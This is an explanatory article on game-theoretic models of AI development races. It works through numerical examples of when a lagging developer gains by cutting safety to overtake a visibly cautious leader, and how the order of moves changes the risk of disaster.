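# Cutting safety corners to overtake an observably cautious AI rival

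## What is an AI race model, and what does it mean to see a rival's caution?

An AI race model is a simplified mathematical account of developers, which may be companies or states, competing to be the first to build a powerful AI system when more careful work takes longer. Researchers build such models to study a common worry in the industry that a developer that slows down for safety may lose its lead to one that does not. Part of the worry is that rivals who can see that a developer is careful can infer that it is slow, and one slightly behind might drop some of its own precautions to overtake it.

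A developer that sees a rival's caution might also ease off. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), begins from that exchange. If both executives meant what they said, a rival's restraint would make their own worthwhile.

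Race models are used to work out which reaction to expect. They come from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) introduces the subject with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than alone at their favourite. A *best response* is a player's best choice given what the other player does. If your friend goes to her favourite shop, your best response is to join her there. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Both friends at her shop is an equilibrium, and so is both friends at yours. Game theory identifies these stable outcomes but, in this example, doesn't determine which one the friends will reach.

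### What a race model contains

The *leader* is whichever of two developers has more capability before either has chosen how much safety to give up, and the *laggard* is the other. The *lead*, Δ, is the leader's capability minus the laggard's, so if the leader is at 0.9 on some scale and the laggard is at 0.7, the lead is 0.2. Models differ in what they count as capability. Roussel and colleagues, who have states in mind, include computing power, research progress and GDP.

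In an AI race model, being first must bring a prize, and losing must hurt at least a little. The *enmity*, e, measures how much losing hurts. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assigns a developer a payoff of 1 for its own safe success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for a rival's safe success. With e = 0.2, a loser still gets 0.8, so a developer has little reason to risk a disaster to win. With e = 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

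Other models define the prize in more commercial terms. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) gives every surviving lab a basic value and adds a prize that only one lab can win. With Gan's numbers, a lab has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize when it is level with two rivals, and a 55% chance when it is a year ahead of them.

A developer's main choice is its *safety level*, s, which measures how much care it takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). In the simplest model, the winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Roussel and colleagues allow only two settings, a pause at s = 1 and a race at s = 0.85, which means a 15% risk of catastrophe. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers and warn that such surveys are very uncertain.

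The *safety–speed tradeoff* is how much speed or capability a developer gives up for each unit of safety. Armstrong and colleagues model it by subtracting a developer's safety level from its capability to get a score, and the developer with the highest score wins. Gan derives it from computing power, since a lab must divide its chips among serving customers, capability research and safety research.

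Halving the share of computing power a lab devotes to capability research need not double the time its progress takes. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a lab that devotes half its computing power to capability research takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. With a quarter, it takes 22.1 months, because the lab's stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime.

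The tradeoff between safety and speed is also a weaker assumption than it may sound. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) assumes only that investment in responsible development increases speed less than the other available investments do, so it can still increase speed somewhat.

The last ingredient is the *disaster*, an accident caused by unsafe development. It harms every developer, except in models where the risk is private. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stake, but each lab bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds, so labs would go too fast even if there were no prize to win. Models differ on how bad the disaster is. Roussel and colleagues let the harm exceed the whole benefit of winning safely, which strongly affects whether a state would rather pause.

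Models in which time passes use a *hazard rate* instead of a single probability. This is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A hazard rate of 1% a month gives a probability of about 11% over a year. The rate can vary. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), it is zero until the most advanced developer gets ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold. Developing no faster than safety work advances is called *pacing*.

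Most of the methods used in AI race models predate concern about AI. In the 1980s economists modelled patent races, in which firms watch each other's progress towards an invention that rewards whoever gets there first. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that a tiny head start can be enough to make a rival drop out if the rival has no way to jump ahead. If it does have a way, such as a chance breakthrough at an intermediate stage or a delay before the leader notices what it is doing, the firms may compete hard. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found that the eventual winner often behaves as if it had no rival. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) added technological uncertainty and found that the leader makes greater efforts than the follower and that efforts rise as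 the gap narrows. In all these models, a losing firm lost only the prize and what it had spent on research. AI race models added the possibility that one competitor's haste causes a disaster that harms the others too, so a rival that slows down reduces the shared danger as well as giving its competitors a chance to get ahead.

### Who moves when

Seeing a rival's caution requires that the rival has already chosen. Not every race model allows for this.

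In simultaneous play, each developer picks its safety level without knowing the other's pick. Two labs that decide a month apart, in secret, are still playing simultaneously. Armstrong and colleagues model the race this way. Their teams may know each other's capabilities, but each has to reason about the others' safety levels without observing them. A developer in such a game can expect a rival to be cautious and respond to that expectation, but it cannot see the caution and react to it. To illustrate how teams might reach the equilibrium, Armstrong and colleagues describe each team repeatedly trimming its safety a little in response to the others' cuts. In the model itself, they skip these steps and solve directly for the equilibrium, where no team wants to cut further.

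When developers play *in sequence*, one commits first and the other responds. For instance, a lab might publicly bind itself to a slower pace, and its rival might then decide how much to spend on its next model. The second developer literally sees the first's choice before making its own, and the first can work out the likely response before it commits.

In a *dynamic* model, teams choose repeatedly as the race unfolds. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race of many rounds, and in each round every team chooses whether to follow safety precautions or ignore them. Faster teams take a larger share of the market, but a team that ignores precautions may be caught, in which case customers refuse its products and it earns nothing from them. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each firm sets its speed at every moment and can stop and restart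 at any time.

When developers interact repeatedly, each can make its restraint depend on what its rival does. A developer can pause today and resume next month if its rival has not followed. But the threat to resume only works if resuming would be worthwhile at that point. Fudenberg and colleagues had already applied this requirement to patent races, counting only equilibria in which no firm relies on an empty threat.

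### What exactly is visible?

*Visible caution* means a developer's high safety level, slowdown or pause that a rival can observe before choosing its own risk. In practice, the rival might see the developer's capability, speed or safety level, and would learn something different from each, though people often speak of caution as a single fact that is either visible or hidden.

Capability is how advanced a developer's AI is. Published models and test scores reveal much of it, though a company may have a stronger model in-house than the one it sells. A laggard that can see the leader's capability knows the size of the lead, but not how carefully the leader is working or how fast it is currently progressing.

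Speed is how quickly capability is changing, and a pause is the extreme case of slowing down. A rival seldom learns of a change immediately. The *detection lag* is the time between a developer's change of speed and its rival's discovery of it. For example, if a lab restarts a paused training run in March and its competitor finds out in June, the lag is three months. This lag can greatly help the developer that changes speed. In one of the patent races modeled by Fudenberg and colleagues, a follower can catch up before the leader responds only because of the lag, and its chance of doing so shrinks to nothing as the lag does.

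The safety level is how much care a lab takes, such as the share of computing power it devotes to safety research or the tests it runs before a release. Armstrong's subtraction ties safety tightly to speed, because a developer's capability and safety level together determine its score. Actual labs have more flexibility. Suppose a lab puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. It could move 20 percentage points from customers to safety and be far more careful without slowing its capability research. It would lose revenue, but a rival would find it no easier to overtake.

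Gan makes a related distinction between two kinds of openness. Outside monitoring of how much computing power a lab spends on safety makes no technical findings public, so it doesn't help competitors catch up. If labs instead publish their capability findings immediately, every lab works from the same frontier and nobody can get ahead. A call for "transparency" could mean either, and the two affect the race quite differently.

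### Reassuring or tempting

Suppose a laggard sees a leader taking great care and moving slowly as a result. The laggard has less need to hurry, because the leader is not about to sprint and, if it wins, will probably win safely, so the laggard will survive to enjoy some of the benefits. But the leader is also within reach, and the laggard may be tempted to pass it with a modest cut in safety, which might be enough. *Overtaking* here means taking more risk than the rival in order to pass it. It is easily confused with matching a rival that already takes risks, which is a different act with a different motive.

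In *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1985), the economists Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer asked what happens when one firm competes more aggressively, by cutting its price or raising its output. If this increases what its competitors would gain from being slightly more aggressive themselves, the firms' actions are *strategic complements*. If it reduces that gain, they are *strategic substitutes*. Applied to safety, a lab takes more care when its rival does if their choices are complements, and less if they are substitutes. Which term applies depends on the firms' incentives, not the type of action, and Bulow and colleagues point out that competition on either price or quantity can be of either kind. We therefore can't infer from two labs being in a "safety race" whether their safety choices are complements or substitutes.

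Two common fears about AI competition assume opposite responses to a rival's caution. In a race to the bottom, each developer cuts safety because the others have cut theirs. This makes their safety choices complements, so the same incentives would also lead each developer to take more care when its rivals do, at least for small changes. The fear that a careful leader invites a reckless challenger treats safety choices as substitutes, where more care by one developer leads the other to take less. Someone can consistently hold both fears only by supposing that the incentives change at some point.

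Roussel and colleagues find both patterns in the same model, depending on the parameter values. In what they call the world of Trust, two states would each prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, and each would pause if it could count on the other to do so. This is the coffee-shop problem with higher stakes. In the world of Subversion, the leader pauses because it strongly fears catastrophe and has a good chance of winning anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

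In Gan's model, whether labs respond to a rival's caution by slowing down or speeding up depends on the size of the prize. Suppose one of N similar labs commits to going slightly slower. The others slow down too if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the basic value that each surviving lab keeps, and they speed up if it is less. For three labs, the threshold is three times the basic value.

When one lab holds back, its rivals are more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe. If the prize is large, this leads them to show restraint too. But with three or more labs, a further head start also improves each rival's odds by more than before, which encourages speed, and this effect outweighs the first when the prize is small. In Gan's baseline the two effects balance exactly, so a small act of restraint by one lab leaves the others' speed unchanged.

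## When does seeing a cautious rival make it pay to cut corners?

A laggard that sees a careful leader within reach has to weigh the gain from winning against the danger it would have to add to win. The game that Armstrong and colleagues devised in 2013 and published in *AI and Society* in 2016 is simple enough that we can calculate both amounts by hand. Economists still cite it, and Gan, for example, credits it with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken a developer's incentive to be safe.

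### The game

Each team's score is its capability c minus its safety level s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that a firm with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's win as 40% as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues consider enmity (e) only up to 1, so they leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's win.

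Because the score is capability minus safety, the two are in the same units, and a leader can use its lead to be more careful. A leader that is 0.1 ahead in capability can be 0.1 more careful than the laggard and still tie. To win, the laggard must be less careful than the leader by more than 0.1.

Armstrong and colleagues are best known for finding that teams that know each other's capabilities can run a higher risk of disaster. But the teams in their model choose their safety levels at the same time, without seeing each other's, so we have to change the game slightly to study a team that can see its rival's caution.

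### Letting the laggard look

Suppose the leader sets its safety level and the laggard sees it before choosing its own. Armstrong and colleagues don't analyse this case. The illustration below keeps their scores and payoffs and changes only what the laggard can see.

The laggard can concede by taking full care and letting the leader win. It then gets 1 − e if the leader's AI works, which happens with probability s, so conceding is worth (1 − e)s on average.

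It can instead overtake, but it needs a safety level below s − Δ to get the higher score. Further cuts would add danger without helping it win, so it picks a level just under s − Δ. It gets 1 if its AI works, so overtaking is worth almost exactly s − Δ.

The gain from overtaking is the difference between the two:

(s − Δ) − (1 − e)s = e·s − Δ

Overtaking pays when e·s is greater than Δ or, put another way, when the leader's safety level is above Δ/e.

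The term e·s is what the laggard would gain by taking the leader's place if the AI were no more dangerous. The leader's AI works with probability s, and whenever it works, the laggard is worse off by e than if it had won. The term Δ is the extra chance of disaster, above the leader's, that the laggard has to accept to take that place. In a disaster, it would lose the whole prize.

In this game, a careful leader tempts the laggard because winning is worth more, not because a slow leader is easier to pass. The laggard has to undercut the leader by the same Δ whether the leader is careful or reckless. Winning is worth little against a reckless leader, because a disaster is likely whoever comes first. A careful leader is about to collect a prize that will probably survive, and the laggard can take it by adding a small risk.

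Take a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5. The threshold, Δ/e, is then 0.2.

| Leader's safety level | Value of overtaking | Value of conceding | Gain from overtaking | Who wins | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Laggard | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.15 | Laggard | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.025 | Laggard | 85% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | Leader | 80% |

A fully careful leader would have caused no disaster. The laggard passes it with a safety level of about 0.9, and the risk goes from 0 to 10%. A leader at 0.2 keeps its place, because the laggard would gain nothing by passing it, but the risk is 80%. (At exactly 0.2 the laggard is indifferent, and the table assumes that it then concedes.)

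A leader that becomes slightly more careful can increase the risk. If it raises its safety level from 0.2 to 0.25, the laggard decides to overtake, and the risk rises from 80% to 85%. The leader has to go above 0.3 before the risk falls below 80%. Beyond that point the leader still loses, but each further increase in its safety lowers the risk, because the laggard undercuts it by a fixed amount and so becomes more careful too. The laggard is most tempted to overtake when the leader is at full safety, which is also when it takes the most care while overtaking.

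Lower enmity or a wider lead weakens the temptation to cut corners. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find a similar pattern in their model of competing states, where a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* lists conditions that make cooperation on safety easier, including a small gain from being careless when other companies are careful. In this game, that gain is e·s − Δ.

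Bova and colleagues study one way to lower the enmity. Under a *windfall clause*, firms promise in advance to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI. A firm then loses less when a rival wins, because part of the rival's profit goes to causes that the firm values too. Suppose firms consider the donations 40% as bad as a disaster, on the same scale as enmity. Bova and colleagues' formula then implies that pledging half the profits would cut the effective enmity from 0.5 to about 0.31 and raise the threshold from 0.2 to 0.32. The laggard would still overtake a fully careful leader. Firms would have to pledge about 87% of the profits to remove that temptation at a lead of 0.1.

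### Does this agree with the original game?

Armstrong and colleagues solve for the safety levels that teams reach when capabilities are public and everyone chooses at the same time. The leader wins with a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity, or with full safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2, equal to the threshold above.

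The match arises because, in equilibrium, the leader is as careful as it can be without making it worthwhile for the laggard to undercut it, and the laggard decides whether to undercut by comparing the same payoffs as before. Armstrong and colleagues explain similarly that when the leader's safety level is Δ/e, winning would not compensate the laggard for the extra risk.

They give only the leader's safety level. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also derive the laggard's, which is (1 − e)Δ/e, or 0.1 with these numbers. The leader is 0.1 more capable and 0.1 more careful, so their scores are almost equal and the leader only just wins. The laggard expects to lose, and being reckless does it no harm because only the winner can cause a disaster. But its recklessness forces the leader down to 0.2. The leader could be more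 careful if the laggard were.

The calculation with a visible leader and the published equilibrium give the same threshold at which cutting corners starts to pay, but very different levels of risk. The risk is 80% when both teams choose blind, compared with 10% when the laggard passes a leader that is visibly taking full care.

### Backfires compared with what?

With visible caution, the risk is 10%, which is worse than the 0% the leader would have achieved had nobody passed it but much better than the 80% of the ordinary race.

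The comparison with the ordinary race also holds on average across possible leads, not just at a lead of 0.1. Suppose each of two teams' capabilities is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is still 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues' formula then gives an average risk of about 42% when capabilities are public. If the leader instead always took full care where the laggard could see it, and the laggard overtook whenever it benefited from doing so, the average would be about 17%.

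However, with an enmity of 0.5, a leader that takes full care raises the risk if its lead is between a third and a half. With a lead of 0.4, for example, the leader in the ordinary race has a safety level of 0.8 and wins, so the risk is 20%. If it takes full care instead, the laggard passes it with a safety level of about 0.6, and the risk is about 40%. The leader would make everyone safer by being slightly less careful and staying in front.

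Neither comparison isolates the effect of the leader's care being seen, because in each one the leader's or the laggard's behaviour changes for other reasons. To isolate it, we need to compare two cases in which the leader takes the same care but the laggard can see that care in only one.

Suppose the leader takes full care but hides it. In the original game no leader would take full care, since it would expect to lose to a rival at a safety level of 0.1, so this leader must have a reason outside the payoffs, such as its founders' convictions or a regulator's order. The laggard doesn't know this. It assumes that the leader is at 0.2, as in the equilibrium, and chooses 0.1 for itself. It wins by a wide margin, and the risk of disaster is 90%.

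If the laggard had seen the leader's caution, it would have overtaken with a safety level of about 0.9, and the risk would have been 10%. The laggard wins either way, but if it cannot see how much speed the leader has given up for safety, it cuts its own safety far more than it needs to.

The result holds even when the laggard is not indifferent between competing and conceding. A laggard that expects 0.2 is indifferent, so it might as well concede, but one that expects 0.3 strictly prefers to compete. It chooses a level just under 0.2, and the risk is about 80%, still far above the 10% that would follow if it could see its rival.

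This supports the case for labs showing how careful they are. OpenAI has argued that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust others to reciprocate, and that they can build this trust by being transparent about the resources they invest in safety. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom thought openness about safety measures was plausibly beneficial, but warned that openness about source code, science and possibly capability could tighten the race. He had in mind sharing safety techniques, which goes further than letting a rival see how much care a lab takes. In the game, showing caution works without trust or goodwill, because a laggard that is trying to win still raises its safety level from 0.1 to about 0.9 when it sees the leader's caution.

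### A rival that would have given up

The analysis so far assumes that the laggard gives up only safety to compete. In practice, staying in a race also means paying for chips, power and engineers, and a developer that doubts it will gain much may prefer to do something else. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this out, because it fixes every state's budget and so its place in the race. They note that if states had to pay to compete, some might do best to stay out, just as most states have never invested in a nuclear weapons programme.

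Suppose competing lowers the laggard's payoff by 0.05, where winning safely is worth 1. Overtaking is then worthwhile only if e·s − Δ is greater than 0.05, which raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.3.

Suppose the leader's caution is hidden again, and the laggard expects the leader to choose a safety level of 0.2. The laggard could win by choosing 0.1. Winning would be worth 0.1, but competing would reduce that to 0.05. Conceding is worth 0.1, so the laggard stays out, the fully careful leader wins, and there is no disaster.

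If the laggard can see that the leader is at full safety, overtaking is worth about 0.9, or 0.85 after the cost, while conceding is worth 0.5. The laggard therefore enters and wins at a safety level of about 0.9, which creates a 10% risk of disaster.

| | Laggard expects 0.2 and cannot see | Laggard sees full safety |
|---|---|---|
| Competing is free | Competes at 0.1, 90% risk | Competes at about 0.9, 10% risk |
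| Competing costs 0.05 | Stays out, no risk | Competes at about 0.9, 10% risk |

In the bottom row, visible caution fully backfires, because the leader behaves identically in both columns and the outcome is worse only because the laggard sees its caution. Without seeing it, the laggard had given up on the race because it thought a disaster was likely whoever won, which made the prize hardly worth pursuing. Once it sees that the leader is cautious, it concludes that the prize is worth having.

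This happens only if the safety level the laggard expects and the leader's actual level are on opposite sides of the threshold. If the laggard expects a level of 0.5, it will give up the 0.05 and compete anyway, at just under 0.4, with a risk of about 60%. Seeing the leader's full safety would then reduce the risk to 10%, as it does when the laggard can compete without giving anything up.

Being seen to be cautious also does much less harm when it backfires than it prevents when the laggard would have competed regardless. It adds 10 percentage points of risk in the bottom row and removes 80 in the top row. With these numbers, a careful leader that doesn't know which row it is in would be safer on average hiding its caution only if the chance that its rival would otherwise stay out were above 8 in 9, or about 89%. Other numbers would change that threshold, but a leader that wants to minimise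 the risk of disaster should need good evidence that its rival is close to giving up before it decides to look reckless.

The example has a weakness. If the laggard stays out, the leader has no reason to cut safety, so a laggard that thinks this through should expect a careful leader and want to enter. But if the laggard were certain to enter, the leader would cut its own safety to stay in front, and the laggard would have wasted its effort. No fixed pair of choices is stable, and two perfectly calculating developers would have to act unpredictably. The backfire therefore depends on the laggard having misjudged the leader, and seeing the leader's caution does harm by correcting that mistake. Such a mistake is plausible, since a lab that has recently become careful may still have a reputation for haste.

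### What the game leaves out

The laggard in these examples knows exactly how far behind it is. Real competitors can be wrong even about who is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that in the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. By 1961, when the Americans learned of the mistake, they had 40 and the Soviets had 4. A developer that overestimates the gap may concede a race it could have won with a small cut in safety, while one that underestimates it may cut safety and still lose.

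The team with the higher score is also certain to win, which Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a strong assumption for research that involves a good deal of luck. In their version, a higher score only improves the odds, by an amount they call the *decisiveness* of the race. We put the same lead of 0.1, enmity of 0.5 and fully careful leader into their formula. If a score advantage of 0.1 gives a team less than about a 58% chance of winning, the laggard has no reason to cut safety. It already has a fair chance of winning by luck, and a cut would improve that chance too little to justify the danger. If the same advantage gives a 73% chance, the laggard cuts its safety level to about 0.82 and wins about 69% of the time, and the overall risk is about 12%. That is close to the result without luck.

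The original game also assumes that the losing team cannot cause a disaster, however careless it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption too, since a state may run dangerous tests of a technology and still come second. They find that the more the loser's safety matters, the less safe the race becomes, because each side gets a smaller share of the benefit of its own care. In their version, a reckless laggard can cause a disaster even if it fails to overtake.

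AI companies may also be in a perpetual race to stay ahead of one another, according to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. The paper suggests that being first may bring them little if latecomers can build on the front-runner's research. A laggard that overtakes in such a race gains a temporary lead, which is worth less than winning outright and which it may have to defend.

Finally, each team chooses only once, so the laggard need not worry that the leader will speed up when it sees the laggard catching up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pause and restart at any moment, so a laggard has to consider whether a cautious leader would stay cautious after being overtaken.

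## Does it matter which developer chooses first?

The order matters a great deal. In the calculations so far, the leader's safety level was fixed and only the laggard made a decision. A leader that knows its rival is watching will consider the likely response before deciding how careful to be, and may end up less careful than it would like. If the laggard has to commit first, the leader need not fear being overtaken, and the danger can disappear.

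The results below are again an illustration built on the scores and payoffs of Armstrong and colleagues, not findings from the literature.

Game theorists use *backward induction* to solve games in which players take turns. They start with the last decision and work out the best choice in every situation the last player might face. Then they work out the best choice for the player before, who can foresee those responses. For example, when one child cuts a cake and another picks the first slice, the cutter knows that the other will take the bigger piece, and so cuts evenly. In the race, the developer that chooses second makes the last decision.

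### The leader goes first

As before, the laggard overtakes any leader whose safety level is above Δ/e and otherwise concedes. The leader can foresee this, so it has two options worth considering.

The leader can deter the laggard by lowering its own safety level to Δ/e. It then wins, and its AI works with probability Δ/e, so deterrence is worth Δ/e. Lowering safety further would only reduce the leader's chance of getting the prize.

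The leader can also take full care and let the laggard pass. The laggard then wins with a safety level of about 1 − Δ, and the leader gets 1 − e if the laggard's AI works, so this option is worth (1 − e)(1 − Δ) to the leader. Choosing a level between Δ/e and full care is worse for the leader, because it would still lose and the winner would be less careful.

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, deterring the laggard is worth 0.2 to the leader, while letting it pass is worth 0.45 (0.5 × 0.9). The leader therefore takes full care, the laggard overtakes, and the risk of disaster is 10%. When both choose at the same time, the risk is 80%.

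If enmity rises to 0.9, deterring the laggard is worth about 0.11 to the leader, while letting it pass is worth only 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. The leader therefore drops to a safety level of 0.11 and wins, with an 89% risk of disaster.

In the second case, neither developer overtakes the other. The leader cuts safety because it knows the laggard would pass it if it took full care. An outsider might miss this motive, seeing only a reckless leader and a rival that did not try to pass it. If the leader had taken full care and been overtaken, the risk would have been 10%. Cutting safety adds 79 percentage points to that risk and improves the leader's expected payoff by 0.02.

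With a lead of 0.1, the leader gives way if the enmity is between about 0.13 and 0.87. More generally, the two options are equally good when

Δ = e(1 − e) / (1 + e(1 − e))

The right-hand side is never more than 0.2, so a leader more than 0.2 ahead always keeps its place. A slightly larger lead can therefore make the risk much higher. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader 0.19 ahead lets the laggard pass, and the risk is 19%. A leader 0.21 ahead defends its position with a safety level of 0.42, and the risk is 58%.

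### The laggard goes first

Suppose instead that the laggard publicly binds itself to a safety level, and the leader then chooses its own. The leader can win while being up to Δ more careful than the laggard. It always wants to do so, since winning gives it both the full prize and a safer AI than the laggard would have built.

The laggard knows it will lose whatever it does, so it can only influence how safely the leader wins. If the laggard takes no care, the leader has to lower its safety level to about 0.1 to stay in front, and a disaster is 90% likely. If the laggard commits to any level above 0.9, the leader can take full care and still win, so there is no risk. The laggard then gets 1 − e for certain, which is its best possible payoff, so it chooses to be careful whenever enmity, e, is below 1.

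The table gives each developer's expected payoff with a lead of 0.1. The rows where both developers choose at once use the equilibrium that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

| Enmity | Who chooses first | Who wins | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both at once | Leader | 0.20 | 0.10 | 80% |
| 0.5 | Leader | Laggard | 0.45 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 0.5 | Laggard | Leader | 1 | 0.50 | 0% |
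| 0.9 | Both at once | Leader | 0.11 | 0.01 | 89% |
| 0.9 | Leader | Leader | 0.11 | 0.01 | 89% |
| 0.9 | Laggard | Leader | 1 | 0.10 | 0% |

A laggard's visible caution is therefore much more useful than a leader's in this game. It removes the leader's reason to hurry, while a leader's caution gives the laggard a chance to overtake.

At an enmity of 0.5, each developer would like the other to go first. The leader gets 1 if it goes second and 0.45 if it goes first, while the laggard gets 0.9 if it goes second and 0.5 if it goes first. Both developers do better under either order than if they choose at the same time, but if each holds out for the order it prefers, they may end up choosing at the same time anyway, with an 80% risk. At an enmity of 0.9, both do best when the laggard goes first.

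### Favourites and underdogs

Economists have studied the order of moves in *contests*, where rivals such as athletes, lobbyists or firms seeking a patent put in effort to win a prize. The favourite is the player with a better than even chance of winning when both choose their effort at the same time, and the other is the underdog. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, found that a favourite that can commit first puts in more effort than when both choose at the same time, while an underdog that can commit first puts in less.

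Baik and Shogren (1992), in a comment on Dixit's paper, found that if the players can also choose when to move, the underdog goes first and the favourite waits. According to Baik, Lee and Lee (2022), in *Endogenous timing in three-player Tullock contests*, this suits both sides. By committing early to a low effort, the underdog shows that it doesn't want a big fight, and the favourite can then respond with just enough effort. Baik and Shogren point out that the total cost to society rises if the favourite moves first and falls if the underdog does.

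We can compare this with the AI race by treating cutting safety as effort, since it improves a developer's chance of winning but has a downside. The laggard's early promise to be careful then corresponds to the underdog's low effort, and it calms the leader in the same way.

The race is even more like an *all-pay auction*, in which everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder takes the prize. In both, the top score is certain to win. *The Generalized Stackelberg Equilibrium of the All-Pay Auction with Complete Information* (Konrad and Leininger, 2005) shows that when a strong bidder faces one weaker rival and goes first, the strong bidder must bid as much as the rival could afford to. This leaves it no better off than if they had bid at the same time. If the strong bidder goes last, the rival bids nothing and the strong bidder wins for free. The leader's payoffs at an enmity of 0.9 follow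 the same pattern. It gets 0.11 when it goes first or when both choose at once, and 1 when it goes last.

But the analogy fails when the leader goes first. Compared with simultaneous play, Dixit's favourite fights harder, while the leader in the AI race never cuts safety further and, at an enmity of 0.5, stops fighting altogether. A loser in Dixit's contest gets nothing, but a developer that loses to a safe rival still gets 1 − e. Giving way can therefore be attractive, especially because a careful leader also makes the laggard more careful.

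The other difference is that in an ordinary contest each player's effort uses up only its own resources, while in the AI race the winner's cut in safety endangers everyone. *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models* (Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi, 2010) studies a contest closer to the AI race, because each side's effort shrinks the prize for both. The model doesn't include a disaster, but the shared loss is enough to overturn Baik and Shogren's result. If each player responds to more effort from the other with more of its own, either order of moves can be an equilibrium, and both players prefer either order to choosing at the same time. The two developers are in that situation at an enmity of 0.5.

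To predict which order players would settle on, Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi use a standard criterion. For each order, they multiply the losses the two players would suffer if both ended up choosing at once, and they predict the order with the larger product. In their worked example, the underdog goes first. The same is true in the AI race, where the product is 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32, if the laggard goes first, and 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.20, if the leader does. This is only weak evidence that real developers would settle on the safer order, since it requires the leader to wait for the laggard to choose.

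Laboratory contests give mixed support to the theory. Shogren and Baik (1992), in *Favorites and Underdogs*, found that favourites who moved first did put in too much effort, and underdogs often gave the best response. In *An experiment on sequential rent-seeking* (2000), by Weimann, Yang and Vogt, the theory predicted an advantage for first movers, but second movers did better, and their ability to exploit first movers prevented an efficient and fair result. In *Competing for market shares* (2019), many first movers invested less than the theory predicts, apparently hoping that the second mover would hold back too. A leading AI developer that visibly slows down is making a similar bet. However, no player in these experiments could cause a disaster that hurt both sides.

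### How far can we trust these results?

The first developer to choose has to stick to its choice, though it will often want to change it. If enmity is 0.5 and the leader chooses full care, the laggard passes it with a safety level just under 0.9. If the leader could then lower its own level to just under 1, it would regain the lead and raise its expected payoff from 0.45 to almost 1. Similarly, if a careful laggard chose first and the leader then settled on full care, the laggard could win by dropping to just under 0.9, which would raise its payoff from 0.5 to about 0.9. Both of the safer outcomes therefore need a commitment that is hard to undo, such as a binding contract or a regulator's order, rather than a blog post announcing a slower pace.

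Letting developers revise their choices can also reduce the risk. At an enmity of 0.9, the leader deters the laggard, which concedes. If that concession were final, the leader could then return to full care and still win. The 89% risk arises because the leader has to choose while the laggard can still respond. If both could keep revising their choices, we would need a different model.

The order also matters only if the second developer observes what the first has chosen. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) shows that in ordinary contests the benefit of committing first disappears if the second player must pay to see the first player's effort, however little it costs. The second player can work out how much effort the first should have chosen, so it won't pay to check. But if it doesn't check, the first player has no reason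 to choose that level of effort.

The proof concerns contests in which effort only improves the odds of winning, so it doesn't carry over directly to a race that the top score always wins. A similar problem arises here, though. A leader that is sure the laggard will be careful has no reason to pay for an audit, and a laggard that expects no audit can secretly drop below 0.9 and win.

Morgan and Várdy find that commitment keeps its value if the second player can look at the results of the first player's effort at a small cost. Those results depend partly on luck, so looking tells the second player something it couldn't have worked out in advance. By the same reasoning, a lab might pay to test a rival's finished model even if it thought it knew the rival's plans. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) restores the value of commitment by letting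 the second player choose how precise a signal of the first player's effort to buy. This result requires the first player to be the favourite and to choose its effort partly at random, and it is hard to imagine a lab setting its safety policy that way.

A third developer could also change the order of moves. In the three-player contests that Baik and colleagues analyse, if the players are not too unequal, they all choose to move early and so move simultaneously. A player that waited would do worse, because the other two would be competing with each other and wouldn't hold back. If AI developers behaved similarly, one laggard's promise of restraint might not be enough to let the leader relax.

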